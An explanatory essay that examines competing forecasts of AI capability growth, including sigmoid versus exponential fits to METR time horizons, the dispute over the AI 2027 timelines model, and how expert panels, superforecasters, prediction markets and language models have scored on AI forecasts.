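Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data support levelling off about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a single sigmoid to the 50 percent time horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so by this curve growth was already slowing. METR had also considered a sigmoid but reported an inflection point far in the future.

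The difference probably has much to do with how each side measures error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value counts equally for every system. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in minutes. Predicting 8 minutes for a system with a 4-minute horizon then gives a squared error of 16, while predicting 320 minutes for a system with a 160-minute horizon gives 25,600. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest systems, which have the longest horizons. On a linear axis, those horizons rise in a nearly straight line, which the middle of a sigmoid can fit closely.

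By this measure the sigmoid fits much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 5 minutes compared with 18. But an error of 5 minutes, which is small for GPT-5, is many times GPT-2's entire horizon of a few seconds at most. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the two fits minimize different errors and each curve is tested on the same data used to fit it. The result also matches the pattern Sandberg and colleagues described, in which logistic fits tend to place the inflection point near the present.

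A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so newer systems allow a rough test. The fitted inflection is in June, two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 138 minutes on METR's original tasks. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its height in June was below about 138 minutes, so its ceiling is at most about 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours. GPT-5's horizon is 55 percent longer on METR's newer task set, and raising the ceiling by the same factor gives about 7 hours.

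The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted was almost certainly too low, though one with a later inflection point could still fit the newer data. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, three months after the last system in the fit. That estimate alone isn't conclusive, because METR's interval for it starts at 5 hours and some of Barry's alternative calculations give 7 hours or less. But METR then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over twice the adjusted ceiling.

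### Base models and reasoning as separate sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. They suggest that scaling up the data and size of base models drove early progress and then ran into high costs. Developers next trained models to reason, starting with OpenAI's o1, and this new technology improved quickly, as new technologies often do. Their second model multiplies the two contributions:

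horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are each sigmoid functions of time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. The reasoning term is zero for systems without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

A simplified version without the constants shows how one technology can prolong growth after another has levelled off. Here the base reaches its inflection point at time 4 and reasoning at time 8:

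| Time | Base | Reasoning | Product | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | – |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 31-fold |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 12-fold |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4.7-fold |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.1-fold |

The product still grows almost fivefold between times 6 and 8, when the base has nearly stopped improving. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. The growth rate of these simplified products can only fall, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because its reasoning term takes effect with the first reasoning systems.

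The two-part model has a typical error of 14 minutes. When Ge and colleagues replaced both sigmoids with exponentials, the error rose to 54 minutes, which they take as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible. This is weak evidence, because with a very small reasoning term the exponential version is practically the same as METR's exponential, which has a typical error of only 18 minutes. The exponential version did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the results on individual tasks and then judged it by its error in minutes.

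Until about 3 July 2026, the two-part model gives nearly the same values as METR's long-run exponential, so METR's horizons from before then can't be used to test the predicted plateau. Horizons in early 2026 were above that exponential trend, which is evidence against both forecasts about equally.

The best evidence from after July is the report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a working week long. Continuing the long-run trend from GPT-5's original 138 minutes gives a horizon of about 7 hours in June 2026. If the base has nearly levelled off by then, the horizon can at most roughly double afterwards, to about 13 hours, or 21 hours on METR's newer tasks. A working week would be well above either figure. But this ceiling is a rough calculation, and the Astra figure is also uncertain.

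The model is also hard to test, because Ge and colleagues expect a plateau only if no further breakthrough matches the introduction of reasoning. They leave it to others to judge how likely such a breakthrough is. If horizons keep growing, either the model was wrong or a breakthrough occurred. To test the model properly, forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a breakthrough.

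Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to provide a rigorous forecast themselves. They consider continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", although its abstract repeats this aim. The failure of their single sigmoid supports their point about fragility in one way, because it fitted the recent data closely but was wrong within months.

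### Small gains in reliability, large gains in length

The case for acceleration often starts from the idea that a long task is a chain of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, a system completes n steps in a row with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the longest chain that the system completes half the time:

50 percent horizon in steps = ln 0.5/ln p

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | 50 percent horizon |
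|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 10 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 6,931 steps |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues that found shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can still produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete.

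Whether the argument implies acceleration depends on how the error rate falls, so a forecaster who uses it has to forecast the error rate. If the error rate halves every year, the horizon roughly doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the error rate instead falls by 2 percentage points a year from 10 percent, the horizon goes from 7 steps to 8, 11, 17 and 34, and becomes infinite in the fifth year, when no errors remain.

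Error rates may fall especially fast if systems learn to repair their mistakes. A system that gets 99 percent of steps right and corrects nine out of ten errors in time performs like one that gets 99.9 percent right.

METR's results do not quite match the simplest version of the argument, in which every step has the same probability p of success. In that version, the 80 percent horizon is ln 0.8/ln p steps, about a third of the 50 percent horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that it was about a fifth, and for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. Success rates therefore fall more gradually as tasks get longer than they would if every step were equally risky. Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length would produce this pattern.

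*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a task as an opponent in a contest. A system with twice the task's strength wins two thirds of the time. If strength is measured in task length, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which is somewhat closer to METR's results. The post suggests that an ideal model would let longer tasks have both more steps and harder steps, but that the data are probably too noisy to fit such a model.

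### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known accelerating forecast is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the two forecasting models behind the scenario extends METR's 80 percent horizon until it reaches the level such a system would need. Eli Lifland put that level at 10 years, while a colleague put it at 1.5 months.

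The model gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

The total never exceeds 10T, so with a first doubling of 4 months the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months:

| Growth of the horizon | Doublings | Exponential, 4 months each | Each doubling 10% shorter |
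|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 13 months | 12 months |
| 32-fold | 5 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 1,024-fold | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 32,768-fold | 15 | 60 months | 32 months |
| About a million-fold | 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| Infinite | – | Never | 40 months |

After the time horizon has grown tenfold, the exponential and accelerating curves differ by only about six weeks. A 40 percent error in a measured horizon shifts the timing by about as much, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows 40 percent in two months. METR's confidence interval for a single system can be much wider than that. After 15 doublings, the accelerating curve is more than two years ahead.

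The date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends entirely on the first doubling time and how much each later doubling time shortens. *AI 2027*'s central values, 4.5 months and 10 percent, put that date 45 months away. Changing the shortening to 8 percent gives 56 months, and also changing the first doubling time to 6 months gives 75. The re-analysis on LessWrong tried to estimate the date from METR's results, but the estimate stayed close to its prior, so forecasters have to choose the rate of shortening themselves.

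### The dispute over AI 2027

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examined the model and its code. One of its objections was that the present horizon has no effect on the date when the horizon becomes infinite. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the program still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. The accelerating curve covers the roughly 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes in only 44 months.

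titotal also showed how little the data restrict the choice of curve. A version of the accelerating curve with doublings that shorten by 8.4 percent fits METR's points closely. So does a second curve with the same number of adjustable constants, which speeds up more gently. The first becomes infinite before 2030, whereas the second predicts a horizon of a few months at that time. With only 11 data points, titotal considered the full model, which has at least nine constants, far too complicated.

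Some of the criticism concerned the assumption in *AI 2027* that better AI systems speed up the development of the next ones. The model applies this speed-up to its exponential version too. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, the model implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. One of the model's forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3 to 30 percent.

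*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the AI Futures Project's views as of early December 2025, agrees that many curves fit the past and that the model had contained errors. One error affected the research speed-up, which was meant to grow from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway along, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had intended to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1 (0.1 and 7.5), which is 0.87, so the speed-up should have been 1.87.

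Correcting this mistake delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including some suggested by another critic and the group itself, moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. This 27-month shift came from correcting the model rather than from new data about AI, and it is larger than the gap between many of the rival curves.

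The group said it should have given the accelerating curve more than the original 45 percent of the weight. One reason was that METR measures a task's length by the time people take to do it, so an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if anyone builds such a system. METR had made the same argument in its original paper.

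The other reason is that longer tasks require different skills. Going from 1-minute to 2-minute tasks takes mostly specialized knowledge, which differs from task to task. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would depend more on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills help with long tasks of every kind, so the group expects later doublings to need less additional progress.

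titotal finds both reasons weak. Success rates might keep falling as tasks get longer, in which case no system would have an infinite horizon. Long tasks may also be harder for language models than for people, because the models learn from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of one-hour ones.

The argument from infinity implies that growth must speed up eventually, but not when, a further limit that the group partly acknowledges. Horizons could grow exponentially for years and accelerate only near the end. Lifland's intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. His estimates of the difficulty of doublings at different lengths implied that each doubling between hours and weeks needs about 7 percent less progress than the last, while each one between weeks and years needs 30 percent less. If he is right, METR's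 results so far are weak evidence of how strong the acceleration will be, because almost all of them fall below the range where he expects it to become substantial.

The group also replied to the objection about nanoseconds, arguing that the length of a doubling should depend on the level AI systems have reached, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a reasonable defence of the idea, but the program treated the starting horizon and the length of the first doubling as separate inputs.

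By December 2025, the group had also raised its median estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, and assumed that each doubling would take 8 percent less time than the one before, rather than 10 percent. Both changes delay the forecast. When the scenario came out, its authors had presented 2027 as the most likely single year, not as their median. Lifland's overall median was then 2030, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028.

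### The curves against later results

titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and noted when their 80 percent horizons would reach the two levels that *AI 2027*'s forecasters had chosen for a superhuman coder:

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with faster AI research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
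| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves predicted a horizon of at least six weeks at an 80 percent success rate by the middle of 2026, and they were wrong. In September 2026, the most capable systems had a reported horizon of about a working week, probably at the easier 50 percent rate. The second curve used one forecaster's central values, and the full model also covered slower cases, so the curve's failure does not refute the whole forecast.

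The scenario also predicts faster progress than has occurred so far. It describes systems that, by March 2027, complete tasks that would take a person several years, with 80 percent reliability. Even if the working week counted as an 80 percent horizon, reaching two years of work by then would require six to seven doublings in six months, or about one every four weeks. METR's fastest measured doubling time is about three months.

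The slower curves are much harder to separate. METR's original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out almost a year later. The table extends three curves from that starting point, leaving out any speed-up of AI research:

| Curve | February 2026 | March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 49 minutes | 3 hours |
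| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 95 minutes | 12 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 115 minutes | 52 hours |

METR's results for Opus 4.6 give an 80 percent horizon of about 71 minutes, between the first two rows. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80 percent horizons should perhaps be 20 percent longer, and does not rule out 50 percent longer, so the figure could be anywhere from 71 to 107 minutes. If METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved, it would exceed two hours and favour the accelerating curve. By March 2027 the curves should be far enough apart for a measurement to distinguish them, if METR has enough long tasks to measure 80 percent horizons of 12 and 52 hours reliably.

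## Expert panels and forecasting platforms: their AI forecasts scored

Many AI forecasts come from groups. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers submit estimates and the platform combines them. For panels and tournaments, researchers recruit the forecasters, often including superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events. Forecasts can be scored only after the question resolves, meaning its outcome is clear. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Most resolved forecasts concern benchmark scores no more than a few years ahead.

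### Mathematics scores three years early

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results were:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
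| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to deceive the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges, even though the forecasters had expected larger gains on MATH every year. They expected the top score to rise from 6.9 percent in 2021 to about 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. Google's Minerva model then reached 50.3 percent, roughly the level they had forecast for 2025. Google published the result on the last day that counted for scoring the forecast. If it had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7 percent on that day, and the same forecast would have been too high.

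The prizes were small, about $20 per person for each question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid a group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and in 2022 Minerva already matched their 75th-percentile forecast.

Forecasts for the following June were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared his own predictions with those of other groups. The best MATH score rose to 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far above their range. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had estimated that developers could reach 74.2 percent just by combining two existing systems.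 One participant guessed that Hypermind had lowered the predictions of less informed forecasters by displaying the current score next to the question. Those forecasters would then have adjusted too little from the last value, which may also be what causes trend damping.

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, and Minerva was released during it. The 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55 percent, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

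The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
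|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving rapidly, so they were not four independent surprises. But both groups erred in the same direction each time, and the superforecasters were further off.

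Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still did not outperform trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes the rules' success to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a trend line would have done better on the AI questions, and a line through the 2021 MATH scores would not have predicted Minerva's score.

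Linear extrapolation has done well at predicting one AI milestone, the point when language models match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* extended the models' past improvement linearly and predicted that this would take about a year. According to the post introducing it, the statistician Nate Silver expected 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen 1 to 2. In 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result close to Cowen's forecast. However, the margins of error overlap substantially, and the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

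### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did with green technology in the 2022 tournament. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Energy experts had earlier underestimated solar power.

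Forecasts about AI have also erred in both directions. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. The forecasts had no detectable bias overall, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by too little to rule out chance.

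When these forecasts were too high, they tended to miss by a lot. The outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, although the second range should contain four times as many outcomes as the first. Prieto doubts that all these questions measure AI progress well. Some were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and others were about the number of papers published over six months, which may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

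### One-year forecasts for 2025

A more recent test comes from an online survey by the website AI Digest. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Quantity | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
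|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
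| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The respondents had volunteered through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents with early dates for that milestone were no more accurate on benchmarks than those with later ones. News that arrived during the survey probably helped accuracy more than expectations of fast progress did. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10 percent above it.

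A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Several who gave low forecasts for Cybench said only that the tasks were hard, and did not extend the benchmark's past trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking. Some respondents forecast scores near 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Some forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its tasks. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered this ceiling.

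The revenue forecast had the largest error. Many respondents wrote that they were extending growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025. The survey's starting figure was also out of date. Epoch AI puts the true value at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, so a correct starting point would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between the forecast and the result.

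The respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. For revenue, 58 percent of these ranges contained it, compared with 87 percent for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Unlike most benchmark scores, revenue has no ceiling to limit how far a forecast can miss, but one revenue figure is too little evidence to show that forecasters generally do worse on quantities without a ceiling.

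The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated almost every benchmark. She had also predicted revenue of about $17 billion by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth factor that turned out to be too small.

### The expert panel and prediction markets

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed more than 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Some of the superforecasters were among the most accurate 2 percent in a geopolitical tournament, while others qualified through public competitions (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Murphy, Rosenberg and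 colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so the panel's medians conceal a wide range of views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 that asked for forecasts of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

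The apparent four years of progress in a few weeks comes from a very small test. A reader pointed out that it contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each and three between them. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5 percent of the time, and taking the highest score among several models makes such a lucky result more likely. The benchmark's organizers also replace its problems regularly, so later models may score lower on a new set. The Forecasting Research Institute will still count the result as at least 33 percent, because the question asked for the highest score.

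Traders on prediction markets have made similar errors. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a 4 percent chance to a score of 90 percent or more on the benchmark's hardest problems by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September, according to the Chinese news outlet QbitAI. Between those dates, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Some of those errors could have prevented correct answers from counting, so the traders were partly forecasting scores on an earlier version of the test.

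In another market, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025), traders bet on the longest 50 percent time horizon among models released by the end of August 2026. In December 2025, they gave a 69 percent probability to a horizon below 12 hours and 15 percent to 16 hours or more. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is in the range the traders thought unlikely, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

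Cotra made a bolder forecast in January 2026, predicting that the record time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record on METR's chart was then 4 hours 49 minutes, so her forecast implied a doubling about every five months. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the forecast already seemed clearly too low by early March.

She had also listed ten tasks, giving AI systems about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five by the end of 2026 and about a 20 percent chance for each of the other five. By August, AI systems were well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, where several had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their progress in everyday organizing was slower. She could not tell whether an AI agent could plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, and she considered planning a wedding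 with 100 guests far out of reach. Overall, she estimated that systems were reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She cautions that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI systems tend to do better on such tasks.

### Did the panel flatten the time-horizon trend?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which the panel forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026. Time horizons have a well-known exponential trend, so the answers can be used to test for trend damping. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours.

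Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 2.27-fold, or 1.18 doublings. Spread over the 255 days to the end of the year, this gives

implied doubling time = 255 ÷ 1.18 = about 216 days

The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, from recent data on the same measure. At that rate, the horizon would double twice by the end of the year and reach six hours. On a logarithmic chart, the median expert's line is about 59 percent as steep as the institute's.

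This could be trend damping, but 216 days is almost exactly seven months, the doubling time in METR's original paper. Someone who extended that trend from 1.5 hours would get 3.4 hours without assuming any slowdown. The forecast looks damped only relative to recent growth. An expert could have given the same number because they distrusted a short stretch of fast growth or had not followed the newer estimates.

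METR needs time to test a new system, so its record is always somewhat out of date. But if the delay stays the same, the starting value and the value at the end of the year are equally out of date, and the expected growth between them does not change. For the delay to explain a forecast of 3.4 hours instead of six, it would have to grow by more than three months.

METR's shortage of long tasks is a better reason for caution. The 80 percent horizon has typically been a fifth to a tenth of the 50 percent horizon, so an 80 percent horizon of six hours would correspond to a 50 percent horizon of 30 to 60 hours, at or beyond the length of METR's longest tasks. An expert who knew this might have expected AI systems to reach an 80 percent horizon of six hours without expecting METR to be able to measure it.

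The participants also answered a question that is harder to explain by an old trend. They gave the year in which the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours. Because the record can only rise, the two answers should lie on the same curve, and the growth between them shows what the group expected after 2026:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year of the 8-hour horizon | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
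|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

(The lower figure in each range assumes that the horizon reaches eight hours at the start of the stated year, and the higher figure assumes the end.)

All three groups' answers imply that growth will slow sharply, and the experts' implied doubling time becomes at least four times as long. The horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it kept doubling every seven months, or in early 2027 at the AI Security Institute's rate. The slowdown in the forecasts is consistent with the time-series experiments, but it could also reflect a considered judgement that progress will run into limits. The lack of long tasks may also matter, since METR would need many more of them to confirm an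 eight-hour horizon at 80 percent. Or people may not have compared their two answers, and would have changed one if they had.

The forecast for 2026 soon looked too low. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, 10 percent higher, with 237 days of the year left. Even if the record doubled only every seven months, it would reach almost seven hours by the end of the year. A single result can be unusually high by chance, but any later result above 3.4 hours would also make the median too low. The report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a working week long makes such a result likely. If that is a 50 percent horizon, the usual ratios put the 80 percent horizon at four to eight hours.

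### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Expertise in AI seems to have helped with the AI questions in 2022, when the experts gave higher probabilities to all four outcomes. But over all the resolved questions in that tournament, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks, so it can't be used to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

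In the newer panel, the difference between experts and superforecasters is less consistent. In late 2025, the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to predict more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did. The superforecasters had also raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 more than the experts had. On a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8, the average among participants who answered both in mid-2025 and nine months later rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

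Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are much further from being resolved. To meet the panel's definition, a system must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

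Forecasters often revise such dates, and the revisions can be informative even before the question resolves. Sarma and colleagues report that between two large surveys of AI researchers, conducted a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Metaculus forecasts had moved even further over a longer period, from about 50 years away to about five. But between 2025 and 2026, the Metaculus date for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, moved later. Forecasters on the platform evidently came to think they had expected that milestone too soon, while many benchmark forecasts were proving too low.

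## Language models as forecasters of accelerating series

Researchers now give forecasting questions to language models as well as to people. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, places the models above the general public but below the best human forecasters. Many such comparisons rely on yes-or-no questions. Forecasting a growing quantity also requires estimating how high it might go, and more capable models do worse on some series of this kind.

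### Asking for a range and scoring it

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed language models a series of past values and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the outcome at each future date. The 90th percentile, or p90, is the value the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten.

A standard penalty for one percentile, called pinball loss, depends on which side of it the outcome falls. For p90 it is

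0.9 × (outcome − p90) if the outcome is higher, and 0.1 × (p90 − outcome) if it is lower

Suppose two models forecast the daily cases in an epidemic, and one sets its p90 at 300 and the other at 5,000:

| p90 | Penalty if there are 100 cases | Penalty if there are 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 4,230 |
| 5,000 | 490 | 0 |

If these are the only two possible outcomes, the higher p90 has the lower expected penalty only when the chance of 5,000 cases is above 10 percent. The rule therefore rewards an honest p90. But the penalty has no upper limit. If there were 100 cases, a p90 of 5 million would receive a penalty of about 500,000 points, more than the total for a thousand forecasts penalized 490 points each.

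The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines such penalties over the whole range of the forecast. Most tests of language models use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so it never exceeds 1. A model whose 90th percentile is 5,000 cases and one whose 90th percentile is 5 million could get almost the same Brier score on whether cases will pass 200.

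### Fifty epidemics that turn

Merrill and colleagues tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is +1 if more capable models always have smaller average errors and −1 if they always have larger ones.

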